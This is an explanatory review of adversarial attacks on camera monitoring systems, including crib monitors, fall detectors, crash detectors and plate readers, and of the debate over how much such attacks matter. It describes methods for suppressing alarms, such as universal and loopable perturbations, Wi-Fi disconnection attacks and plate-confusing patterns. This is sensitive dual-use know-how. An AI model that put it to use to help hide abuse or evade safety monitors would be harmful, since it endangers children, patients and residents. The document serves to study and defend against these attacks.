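# Adversarial attacks on camera-based monitoring in smart homes and road traffic systems

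## How monitoring cameras raise an alarm and how an attack misleads them

Camera-based monitoring pairs a fixed camera with a machine-learning model that detects events in the video. In homes and care facilities, these events include a baby climbing out of a crib and an older resident falling. On roads, they include crashes, and some cameras read number plates so that an operator can charge a toll or issue a fine. The model turns the video into scores. When a score crosses a threshold, the software alerts a parent, a nurse or a traffic control room, usually before anyone has looked at the footage.

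An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make the model give a wrong output by altering its input. The attacker may change the video data on its way to the model, shine light into the scene or the lens, or put a printed pattern where the camera will record it. A successful attack can be harder to spot than a cut cable or a covered lens, because the picture may look normal to a person and the system may appear to be running as usual. The attack may suppress an alarm that should have sounded or set off a false one. How easily either happens depends on the steps between the lens and the alarm.

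### From lens to alarm

*Baby Physical Safety Monitoring in Smart Home Using Action Recognition System* (Adewopo, Elsayed and Anderson, 2022) describes a crib monitor designed at the University of Cincinnati with funding from Procter & Gamble. A camera above the crib streams video to the cloud, where a model classifies what the baby is doing. The system is designed so that nobody has to keep watching the screen. If the model detects an unsafe action, such as jumping from the crib, an app turns the parent's phone screen red, rings loudly and vibrates. At other times, the parent can open a live feed or a list of recent actions, and can set the threshold for notifications.

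A camera's image sensor measures light on a grid of points, and the camera turns those measurements into frames. Each pixel of a colour frame holds three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. An encoder compresses the frames, largely by storing the differences between neighbouring ones and discarding detail that people hardly notice. The compressed video then crosses a network to the computer that runs the model. Attackers can also target this link, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) demonstrated with software that scores video for departures from the normal. Designers can protect the link with encryption, as in the assisted-living system that Wang, Pathak and colleagues propose in *A Real-Time Human Action Recognition Model for Assisted Living* (2025), where an encrypted connection carries video from the residents' rooms to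 the cloud.

A single frame rarely shows clearly what somebody is doing, since a person on the floor may have fallen or may be stretching. Many of these systems therefore use action recognition, which classifies what a person is doing from a short clip. Software first has to cut the video stream into clips. A common method is a sliding window, in which all clips have the same length and each starts slightly later than the one before, so that an event split by the edge of one clip appears whole in another. In the roadside crash detector that Adewopo and Elsayed describe in *Smart City Transportation* (2023), a five-second clip starts with 150 frames, but the model receives only every fifth one, 30 in all, each reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. Anything an attacker adds to the video can affect the model only if it survives the loss of frames and resolution, and usually compression as well.

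The classifier gives one raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, such as "accident" and "no accident", only the difference s between the two raw scores matters:

p(accident) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For a two-class alarm, we can call s the score.

A system that sent an alert for every clip scored above 50% would send too many false alerts. One camera produces 17,280 consecutive five-second clips a day, so a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of normal clips would send about 173 false alerts daily. Two further steps reduce that number. The first, smoothing, combines neighbouring outputs so that a momentary error does not trigger an alert. The monitor for premature babies in *Vision-Based Embedded System for Noncontact Monitoring of Preterm Infant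 Behavior* (Mugisha, Kisitu and colleagues, 2025) averages over five frames, a fifth of a second, and sends an alert only for something that lasts, such as more than ten seconds of crying. The researchers tested it on prerecorded material, not on a ward. The second step compares the smoothed output with a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real events that the system flags, but also raises the false alarm rate, the share of normal clips that it flags.

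The system finally sends a notification, which is often what first prompts a person to look at the video. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, studied a Korean hospital ward where an alert enlarges the room's picture on the nurses' dashboard so that a nurse can check it at once. Wang and colleagues likewise have care workers or relatives confirm each flagged clip. This review filters out false alarms but does little to catch events the system misses, because no alert prompts anyone to look.

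### How well the classifiers work without an attacker

The crib monitor's model starts from I3D, a network that had already learned to recognise human actions from Kinetics, a large collection of video clips. I3D uses filters that span height, width and time, so a filter can respond to a movement as well as to a shape. On top of it the Cincinnati group put ConvLSTM layers, which carry a memory from one step of the clip to the next. At each step such a layer computes

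c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

Here c is the memory and g is the new information at step t. Gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep and gate i sets how much of the new information to add, both using numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The memory keeps the layout of the picture, so the network can combine where something happened with when it happened. Starting from I3D also meant that the group didn't need a huge dataset. They collected videos from YouTube, Instagram and similar sites, sorted them into five classes of activity in the crib, and trained the model in about ten hours.

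The finished model classified 99% of its training clips correctly and 90% of the test clips. Some gap is normal, since a model always fits a few particulars of its training clips that do not carry over to others. But cross-validation, which is meant to expose this problem, had also come out at 99%, and that should concern a buyer. In their survey *A Review on Action Recognition for Accident Detection* (2022), Adewopo, Elsayed and colleagues, from the same group, warn that common practice lets samples recur in both training and test data, which inflates the results. This could easily happen when clips are cut from the same original video. A version of the crib model trained on flipped, rotated and blurred clips, meant to resemble messier conditions, reached 85% on the test set.

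The crib model might well do worse in a new nursery, with its own lighting and camera angle, than on clips from the same websites. The crib study also reports success on footage from a live camera but gives no figures. The method in *Posture Based Infant Action Recognition in the Wild* (Huang, 2023) reached 78.0% on ten infant actions in a set of 200 home videos, though the method was different and ten classes are harder to tell apart than five. The crib model's recall of 87% covers all five classes together, so it does not show what share of dangerous moments the monitor flags, which is the figure a parent would most want.

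For the roadside detector, the group kept I3D and ConvLSTM and added optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. Colour frames alone gave 72% accuracy. The best version, which used optical flow and also retrained part of I3D, reached 80% accuracy and a mean average precision (a summary of precision over the range of thresholds) of 87%. Only 194 of the 725 test clips came from fixed traffic cameras. Many of the others came from dashcams, which pose a different problem because they move with the traffic. Accidents appeared in 430 of the 725 clips, a far higher proportion than on any real road. Adewopo and Elsayed acknowledge that a parked car can cause a false alarm, slow traffic can resemble the aftermath of a crash, and dust or smoke can hide important details.

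Research on older people shows most clearly how much worse fall detection can be in real rooms than on a test set. Wang and colleagues trained several networks on about 6,000 clips from a research dataset, labelled as falling, staggering, chest pain or normal activity. I3D and the network they preferred, TimeSformer, each recognised 117 of the 118 falls in the test set. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) put ceiling-mounted depth cameras in the rooms of residents with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. They recorded 74 real falls over 6,272 hours. Their system, which tracks 18 points on the body instead of classifying colour clips, detected 39 of them, or 52.7%. After an update, it detected 23 of 34, or 67.6%. More than half of its alerts were false.

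The two systems differ too much to compare directly, and the percentages are rough because all 74 falls came from six people. Staff reports had picked up only 28.4% of the falls, so the cameras do well by comparison. But a test score near 100% does not predict results in a bedroom. The ward system that Lee and colleagues studied had detected 99.7% of falls in a bench test. The ward recorded 17 falls among 3,002 admissions with the system and 20 among 3,002 matched admissions without it, a difference well within chance. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the device mostly reports falls after the patient is on the floor. Systems like these already miss a fair number of falls, and an attacker who suppresses their alarms adds to that number.

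### What an attack does to the score

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers often apply this limit to each pixel value in the video separately, for example allowing a change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, which hardly anybody would notice on a screen. Even a change this small can make a model classify a fall as a non-fall.

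Take a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in 3 colours. It holds 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers, which software typically rescales to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the model is linear, meaning that the score for "fall" is a weighted sum of all these numbers plus a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each weight w is the gradient of the score for one number, that is, how fast the score changes as that number changes. The worst case for the defender is a clip in which every number with a positive weight has gone down by the full budget and every number with a negative weight has gone up by it. All the small effects then point the same way. If the average absolute gradient is 0.001, the score falls by

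(2/255) × 0.001 × 602,112 ≈ 4.7

The attack lowers the clip's score from 3, a 95% probability of a fall, to about −1.7, a probability of 15%. No single pixel changed the score much. The clip has six hundred thousand pixel values, and each contributed less than a hundred-thousandth of a point on average.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every number moves up or down by 2/255 at random, and every weight has a size of 0.001, the changes largely cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.006. The total effect of random changes grows with the square root of their number, while that of coordinated changes grows in direct proportion to it. A model that copes well with grainy night pictures may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack.

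A real network's score behaves much like a weighted sum only for very small changes to the input. The weights shift as the input moves away from where it started, so the true drop could be smaller or larger than 4.7. The gradient of 0.001 is also an assumption, and an attack cannot darken a pixel that is already black. The attack's effect therefore has to be measured, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong output that the attacker wanted.

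The attacker also needs to know which changes to the video will mislead the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can work this out by calculating its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model, and in the second case hopes that whatever misleads the substitute will also mislead the real model, which researchers call transfer. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) demonstrated transfer for action recognition in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, using changes too slight to notice. Building on shared models probably helps the attacker here. Both Cincinnati systems start from I3D, and Wang and colleagues used an open-source library that offers pretrained networks, including I3D. An attacker who guesses the starting model correctly can start from it too,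 but would still lack the later training on crib or crash videos.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the attacker has the whole clip before altering it. With live video, the attacker must have the perturbation ready before the fall happens. One solution is a universal perturbation, a single fixed perturbation that is computed in advance and works on video the attacker has not seen. Because it has to suit many clips, it probably does less damage to any particular clip than a perturbation made for that clip alone.

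Even an attack that succeeds on one clip may not prevent an alert. Suppose that a fall appears in five overlapping clips, each with a score of 3, and that the system averages the scores. If an attack lowers one clip's score to −1.7, the average falls only to about 2.1, a probability of 89%, and the system still sends the alert. If a universal perturbation runs over the whole stream and has the same effect on all five clips, the average falls to −1.7, a probability of about 15%. The system then sends no alert if the threshold is 50%. A carer who had set the threshold at 10% would still get the alert, but would also get many false alerts on ordinary nights.

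Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) reach a similar view in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, from a survey of attacks on systems that follow people across many frames. Hiding somebody from the detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity a moment later. They also describe the reverse case, in which a modest-looking attack does lasting harm by making the system attach one person's track to another. An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing whether an attempt was a frame, a clip or a whole event.

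### Who might attack, and why

Dela Cruz and colleagues sort attacks by their effect on the system rather than by attacker, so readers have to infer the attackers from who stands to gain and what access they would have.

In a home, the most worrying attacker is a member of the household. A person who abuses a child or an older relative wants to avoid an alarm, and may already have the Wi-Fi password, the app login and hours alone with the camera. Unplugging the camera is far easier than computing a perturbation, but people would ask why it was unplugged, whereas a camera that runs all day without an alert would reassure them. A burglar, by contrast, needs a camera that detects people to miss one person for a few minutes. He probably does not know which model it runs, so he is limited to black-box methods or cruder ones, such as wearing a mask or painting over the lens.

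The most common motive for attacking roadside cameras is probably money. Automatic licence plate recognition (ALPR) finds a plate in an image and reads its characters, so a driver may avoid a toll or speeding fine if it misreads his plate. He can't alter the video, only the surface of his own vehicle, which is in view briefly, at a distance and in weather he can't choose. A vandal wants to cause false alarms, perhaps because he enjoys seeing an ambulance arrive at an empty junction, and doesn't need to be subtle.

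A criminal group has time and a budget, which the other attackers mostly lack. It could buy the same camera, study it for months, and use one universal perturbation against every installation of that model, so the cost per camera would fall with each one. It might want to keep a vehicle out of the record or hide a real event among fake ones. Dela Cruz and colleagues list the second aim among those in the research literature, noting that false detections can flood a system with nonexistent objects and distract its operators.

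## Three views of how much the attacks matter

Researchers disagree about whether any of these attackers would use an adversarial perturbation. Some regard attacks on monitoring models as a distinct safety risk that needs its own tests and defences. Others expect far more harm from ordinary errors and from cruder methods, such as covering the camera or hacking into it. Privacy campaigners and some security researchers hold that people may fairly try to mislead a public camera that records them without their consent.

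### Attacks as a distinct safety risk

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, worry that a monitoring system could miss a mishap at an elderly care facility. Their attacker wants the system to misclassify one kind of action and still classify all the others correctly. They reason that a perturbation that disturbed every class would be noticed, because the system would start reporting many people doing unusual things. They therefore trained a universal perturbation to cause wrong labels for clips of the target action while keeping the labels for all other clips unchanged. It made the model misclassify the target actions more than 80% of the time and left its labels for most other actions unchanged.

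An attack in a care home would target fall detection. The system would still label walking, sitting and sleeping correctly, so the day's log would look plausible to a manager. A staged fall would expose the attack only if the perturbation was running at the time.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* showed a similar weakness outside action recognition, in software that scores video for unusual events. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, examine how realistic the threat to plate readers is, using a rim for the plate instead of altered video. *Position* (2025), a paper on defences with a mathematical guarantee, calls adversarial examples a present danger that will grow as models enter systems that somebody has a reason to manipulate. A fall monitor might become such a system once an insurer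 or a court relies on its log. The same paper warns that the guaranteed defences are not ready for practical use, so one can take the threat seriously without having much faith in current defences.

The weak point in Li and colleagues' case is how much access they assume the attacker has. He knows the model and its training data, and he either intercepts the video on its way to the classifier or has planted malware that alters it there. An attacker with that much control could replay yesterday's footage instead. A replay might fail if a relative opens the live feed and notices the wrong clothes or daylight, whereas perturbed video still shows the room as it is. But perturbed video also shows the crime, so if the system stores it, the abuser leaves evidence against himself for anyone who checks the recording.

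### Cheaper ways to the same end

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went through the scenarios that other researchers had used to justify their work and asked whether a motivated attacker would choose the method in question. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed much the same contest. The attacker receives an input at random and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers live under such a rule, and sorted the possibilities by what an attacker can get away with:

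- an indistinguishable change, which nobody could detect even beside the original;
- a content-preserving change, which can be obvious, as when a pirate crops a boxing match to slip past a copyright filter and his viewers don't mind;
- a non-suspicious input, which only has to look like something real;
- a content-constrained input, which must carry a payload, as spam must carry its advertisement;
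- an unconstrained input, as when a thief tries anything at all to unlock a stolen phone.

They found plausible examples of every kind except the indistinguishable change. The abuser in the care home is not an example of it either, because he needs only a non-suspicious input. The live picture has to look normal, but the relatives never see the original video beside the altered one, so a slightly grainy picture would satisfy them. A defence that stops changes of 2 brightness steps may therefore not stop him.

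Their best-known example concerns stop signs. Researchers had designed subtle alterations to make a self-driving car misread a sign, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs over too, so a safe car must cope with a missing sign anyway. The same reasoning applies to a fixed camera. A monitor that warns the family whenever it loses the picture covers power cuts, cobwebs and burglars who paint over the lens.

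Gilmer and colleagues also considered a driver who wants to avoid a traffic fine by making the software misread his plate. A person may review the photograph, and a motorist ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket, so fooling only the software achieves little. The driver would do better with a spray, a retractable cover or fake mud, which might also fool a human reviewer. This objection holds for cameras that issue fines, but it is weaker for networks that log every passing car for the police to search later, because nobody is likely to review each reading and a misread plate may never turn up in a search.

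In a simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. This has a fair chance of working against ordinary monitors. In tests by Kamo and colleagues, for example, ceiling cameras at first missed nearly half of all real falls. Many defences against perturbations raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

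Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in a separate passage. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over from one model to another. Suppose that somebody hurts an older relative on five occasions. A monitor that misses 30% of such incidents at random would miss all five about 0.2% of the time. An attack that hides each incident with a probability of 80% would hide all five about 33% of the time. These figures treat the incidents as independent, so both are probably too low. A monitor that has failed in a dark corner, or that an attacker has fooled in a particular room, will probably fail there again.

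### What real attackers have done

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from plausibility. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence in the records of a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers inspected about 4,600 of them by eye, until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, and then worked out what had made these pages hard to classify. The most common causes were a company name in an altered style (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used such tricks for decades and can apply them by hand.

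The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, also had few matches. Among more than 1,600 reports, a search for "evasion" found two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked again whether real attackers compute gradients and answered that they could not yet prove it either way. A successful gradient-based attack can look exactly like clever guesswork. For fall alarms, the lack of reports is even weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because staff who find a resident on the floor would assume that a silent alarm was an ordinary miss.

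Apruzzese and colleagues think attackers choose methods by how much effort they take, and that researchers measure this effort badly. Many papers count queries, the number of times the attacker tries an input on the model. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on it, while a single contestant who used 608 queries finished in 12 days. Queries also help only if the attacker can see the result. Many deployed systems are what the researchers call invisible, meaning that ordinary users never learn what the model decided. A driver doesn't find out whether a roadside camera read his plate, so he can't easily improve on a failed attempt. The household member from the previous section can do so much more easily, because he has the app, sees which movements cause an alert, and can practise for weeks.

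Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise find that the threats in academic papers do not always match how companies use AI, because a deployed model is one part of a longer chain of software. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) restates the argument for software that detects network intrusions. It predicts that outsiders, who can't see such a model's gradients or query it, will use changes that require no knowledge of the model.

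That point does not make the model safe, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best, without ever computing a gradient. The strategy is otherwise much the same as in the gradient-based attack. Even if the sceptics are right about how attackers work, a deployer still has to test against this kind of random search.

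Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the question of cost into an equation in 2025. They compare a normal model of accuracy A with a robust one, trained to withstand attacks, whose accuracy is lower by z. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others. The robust model therefore gains A − z on the attacked inputs and loses z on the rest. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when p(A − z) = (1 − p)z, which simplifies to

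z = Ap

If 1% of inputs are attacks, a company with a 95% accurate model should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. The limit is far lower for a home camera, which produces about 6.3 million five-second clips a year. An attacker who interferes for one hour affects 720 of them, which lowers the limit to about 0.01 percentage points, and hardly any robust model would be worth using.

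The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge it can. If it costs r times as much, their equation gives

z = rAp / (1 − p + rp)

If r is 1,000, the same camera could give up almost 10 percentage points. A false alert is a nuisance, while an hour of concealed violence could easily be a thousand times worse. The case against robust models in the home therefore depends heavily on r, which the deployer has to judge.

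In most cases, Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper remedies, such as better access control, regular audits of the model's outputs and rules outside the model. They note that an attacker with full knowledge of a model has usually broken into the company already, so a robust model is a second line of defence. But they favour robust models for governments and their suppliers, for targets that offer a high reward, for models that other companies build into their products, and for products that customers can take home and reverse-engineer. These exceptions cover a good deal of camera monitoring, because road authorities are part of government and anyone can buy a home camera that runs its model on the device.

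### Misleading a camera as self-defence

The privacy argument begins with how much the cameras record. In Norfolk, Virginia, 176 plate-reading cameras from Flock Safety logged a retired veteran 526 times between mid-February and early July, according to a lawsuit described in *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They logged his co-plaintiff 849 times in roughly the same period. Neither had a warrant out against them. In *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, Tsui (2026) also criticizes errors and misuse, including police officers using the technology for stalking.

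Some critics have responded with patterns that confuse the software. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* reports on the designer Kate Rose, who printed clothes with number plates bearing the text of the Fourth Amendment, the US guarantee against unreasonable searches. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity executive, designs patterns for clothing and vehicles. His project, noRecognition, is meant to let people escape automatic detection and algorithmic surveillance, according to Cybercrime Magazine (2026). The camera still records them, as TechSpot points out, but the pattern is meant to keep the software from recognising what is in the image. That may be enough for Swearingen's purpose, because a city can search millions of recognised plates in seconds, while nobody has time to watch the same amount of video.

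Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, give two reasons for evasion: some street cameras stream footage of pedestrians over the internet without their consent, and operators may store footage on insecure servers. The pedestrian in their study evades detection by walking through the parts of the scene where the detector is least confident, without wearing a special pattern. This does little to address either concern, because a pedestrian who escapes the detector still appears in the stream and in any leaked footage. Shams and colleagues also help operators counter this evasion by offering a detection threshold that varies across the scene to make up for the blind spots.

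Benn Jordan, a technologist and musician, made a popular video about how license plate readers work and how a faint pattern can confuse them. Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) presents the video partly as a guide to circumventing cameras that invade public space. DeFlockILM's *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI*, from a campaign against Flock in Wilmington, North Carolina, praises the video but tells people not to copy the method. State law requires a legible plate, and the campaign thinks one altered plate mainly draws attention to its driver. The campaign values Jordan's work as proof that plate readers are fallible, and wants supporters to challenge Flock's contracts at public meetings.

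The law on number plates supports police and road authorities, who also have practical objections to evasion. A pattern that protects a campaigner also protects a hit-and-run driver who buys the same one. And if a junction uses one camera both to track pedestrians and to detect accidents, the accident alarm may also miss a person whom the tracking software can't detect. These are arguments against evasion as a general remedy, but they do little to justify 526 records of a man whom nobody suspects of anything. Limits on searches and storage would address that complaint without interfering with the camera.

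The privacy argument applies only partly in the home. Parents who dislike their crib monitor can switch it off. The argument is stronger for a care-home resident, particularly if her relatives or the staff chose the camera for her. But she is the person most at risk if the camera misses a fall, and she would be safer if everyone knew it was off than if they relied on one that had been fooled.

### Where the views part

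Much of the dispute about homes is over whether an attacker can access the video. Li and colleagues' attack requires someone to get between the camera and the classifier. If encryption and strong passwords keep outsiders out, the remaining attackers are mainly insiders, who can often unplug the camera instead. An outsider who does get in could replace the video with a frozen picture, so they would still need a reason to use a perturbation.

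Drivers and pedestrians can't alter the video directly, so whatever they use has to work despite distance, weather and the camera's processing. Dela Cruz and colleagues stress that results change with the camera and the distance, and that success against a colour camera may reveal little about a night-time system that also measures heat. Privacy campaigners need especially reliable results, since a pattern that worked 90% of the time would still have left the Norfolk veteran with about 53 records. Hiding the plate may not be enough either, judging by the title of Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026).

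Newer models could change how much effort an attack takes, which is central to the sceptics' argument. Apruzzese and colleagues count human time and expertise as a large part of that effort, and AI systems that write and debug the attack code would reduce both. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well such systems can break published defences on their own. It also notes that attackers have little need for advanced models where easy exploits already exist. Camera makers can also use newer models, replacing a narrow classifier with one that describes the scene in words, but experiments are needed to test whether such a model is harder to mislead.

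The camps also count harm differently. A rare attack matters little to people who add up all errors, but it may be the main concern for people who ask about the worst hour of the year. Errors can also be grave when no attacker has fooled the software. A reader's comment on the same Schneier on Security page recounts one such case in San Diego, where police searched Flock's records for a red Alfa Romeo and pursued the wrong car. One of the men they arrested spent a month in jail, although other cameras would have shown that he was not involved.

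Finally, Raff and colleagues assume in their equation that a robust model fully withstands attack. The case for accepting lower accuracy weakens with every attack that gets through. Dela Cruz and colleagues report that a defence designed for one kind of pattern or sensor often fails for others. If this holds for fixed cameras in general, even a deployer who fears attacks may do better to spend the money on a second sensor or a night-time visit from a carer.

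## Can an attacker change the video between camera and classifier?

To alter live video, an attacker needs access to the stream and a perturbation that will work on events that have not happened yet. Researchers have made considerable progress on the perturbation, but most of their work assumes that the attacker already has access.

### Why live video is harder to attack than a stored clip

With a stored clip, an attacker can calculate the gradients, adjust the pixels, check the label and repeat until the label changes. He can't do this with a fall that will happen next week. If he computes the perturbation while the video arrives, the work per second grows in proportion to

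f × b × n

according to Li, Neupane and colleagues, in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, the 2019 conference version of the care-home attack from the previous section. Here f is the frame rate, b is the cost of one gradient calculation and n is the number of calculations the attack needs. At 30 frames a second and ten calculations per frame, the attacker has to run the network forwards and backwards 300 times a second, on whatever hardware he has broken into.

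*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports an attempt to alter the video between camera and classifier on a vehicle's own computer. A one-step attack ran on every frame with little computing power. A stronger attack, which refines each perturbation over several steps, used so much computing power that it also worked as a denial-of-service attack. That would defeat the purpose for an attacker who wants the monitor to appear to be working normally. Delaying the stream by a few seconds doesn't help much, because the delay keeps growing unless the computation keeps pace with the camera.

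An attacker can instead add the same universal perturbation to every frame, which avoids computing a new one each time. *TrackFlood* (2026), which concerns driving video, describes this approach as more realistic for live frames but generally weaker.

Even a perturbation prepared in advance can fail, because the attacker doesn't know where each clip starts. C3D, the network that Li and colleagues attacked, classifies 16 frames at a time, so the attacker might prepare 16 frames of perturbation, one for each position in the clip. If the classifier's clip starts eight frames later than expected, its first frame gets the change meant for the ninth. Full knowledge of the model doesn't reveal the starting point, which depends on when the system began dividing the stream into clips.

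Li and colleagues measured how much a frame's position in a clip affects the perturbation computed for it. They used a standard attack to compute perturbations for the same frame when it was fifth in a clip and when it was ninth. The average correlation between the two was only 0.39, where 1 would mean they were identical.

### A perturbation that works wherever the clip begins

Li and colleagues solved the problem by training a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. The generator turns a list of random numbers into 16 frames of small changes, none larger than 10 brightness steps out of 255. This limit is five times the one in the earlier worked example, and the researchers call the changes "quasi-imperceptible". During training, they add the changes to video clips, pass the clips to C3D and use its scores to improve the generator, leaving C3D unchanged.

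The generator needs a measure of success, called a loss, which training makes as small as possible. Let Q be the probability that C3D gives to the correct label after the attacker has altered the clip. The first version of the loss adds up

−log(1 − Q)

over the training clips. This quantity is about 2.3 when Q is 0.9 and about 0.1 when Q is 0.1, so the generator improves by making C3D doubt the correct label. On UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips showing 101 human actions, the resulting perturbation made C3D mislabel 84.01% of the clips of the target action, applying lipstick. But it also ruined the rest of the output. C3D labelled only 45.2% of the other clips correctly, and reported a crawling baby as somebody cutting food in a kitchen.

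The second version therefore treats the target action and all other actions differently:

loss = λ × Σ(target clips) −log(1 − Q) + Σ(other clips) −log Q

The new term is small when Q is close to 1, so it rewards the generator for not changing how other actions are classified. The weight λ sets the balance, and an attacker who cares most about staying unnoticed would choose a small λ. With equal weights, C3D mislabelled 84.49% of the target clips and labelled 88.03% of the others correctly.

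Those figures are for an attacker who knows where each clip begins. Averaged over all 16 possible offsets, the success rate fell to 68.26%. Li and colleagues then made the perturbation circular. During training, they moved frames from the end of the perturbation to its beginning and added up the loss over every shift. This trained the generator to produce a sequence that works in any rotation, so the attacker can loop it over the stream without knowing where the classifier starts each clip.

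They tested this version on UCF-101 and on Jester, a hand-gesture dataset. The table shows how often C3D mislabelled the target action. The figures in the two attack columns are averages over the offsets.

| Target action | No attack | Ordinary version | Circular version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 4.5% | 68.26% | 84% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 12.9% | 52.42% | 85.14% |
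| Shaking hand (Jester) | 6.3% | 57.78% | 79.03% |

The attack thus exceeded 80% for two of these three actions and came close for the third. It also lowered C3D's accuracy on the other UCF-101 clips from 91.8% to 87.52%. For a camera that classifies one clip every five seconds, that difference means about 740 extra wrong labels a day. Most might be harmless, but a few strange alerts could lead a manager to call a technician. In the Jester test with the sliding hand, accuracy on the other gestures fell from 90.4% to 81.03%.

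Li and colleagues also tried repeating a single frame of perturbation, which removes the alignment problem. It worked on 87.58% of the lipstick clips and 70.92% of the shaking-hand clips, and in the shaking-hand test C3D labelled only 54.83% of the other gestures correctly. The researchers attribute the weaker shaking-hand results to a still pattern having less effect on actions that the model recognises mainly by movement. Falls are probably also recognised this way.

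It is also unclear whether a mislabelled fall would go unnoticed. In one example, C3D misclassified applying lipstick as applying eye makeup, a similar action. The action most similar to a fall may be staggering, which was a separate class in the assisted-living system described earlier and would presumably also bring a carer.

These percentages are for single clips, not whole events. Suppose that a fall appears in five overlapping clips and that the attack has an independent 84% chance of success on each. It would succeed on all five only about 42% of the time, so a monitor that alerts on any one clip would still catch more than half of the falls. A monitor that takes a majority vote to reduce false alerts would miss about 97% of them, so this kind of smoothing may well help the attacker. Overlapping clips tend to fail together, which would bring both the 42% and the 97% closer to 84%.

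All these results assume that the attacker has white-box knowledge and a position inside the stream. Li and colleagues expect that an attacker without white-box knowledge could also succeed through transfer, but they left that for later work. They also added the perturbation directly to test clips. A real intruder would usually have to decode the camera's compressed video, alter it and compress it again, which might remove some of the effect.

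### Disrupting the Wi-Fi instead

Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz needed neither assumption for the main attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*. They interfered with the Wi-Fi connection of an ordinary home camera, an Amazon Blink. In one version they forced the camera off the network with forged disconnection messages, and in a milder version they restricted its bandwidth. The video slowed down, lost resolution or froze, and when the connection returned, the video played fast until it caught up. Connecting the camera by cable would prevent this attack, but encrypting the video would not, because the attacker never reads or edits it.

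The effect on the alarm depends on how the detector works. Two of the three detectors in the study predict the next frame from earlier ones and compare the prediction with the frame that arrives. They express the match as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two frames. If the prediction is typically off by 5 brightness steps, the PSNR is about 34 decibels. If it is off by 20, the PSNR is about 22, and the detector treats the drop as a sign of something unusual. A frozen picture is easy to predict, so the PSNR stays level whatever happens in the room. Video that runs too fast is hard to predict, so it can set off an alarm when nothing has happened.

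To measure the damage, the researchers imitated these effects on two sets of benchmark videos. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal frame a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On one set, about 17 seconds of slowing, freezing and catching up lowered the AUC of the three detectors from 0.85 to 0.684, from 0.885 to 0.74 and from 0.887 to 0.77. On the other set, where they could test only one detector, the same treatment lowered it from 0.728 to 0.55, little better than guessing.

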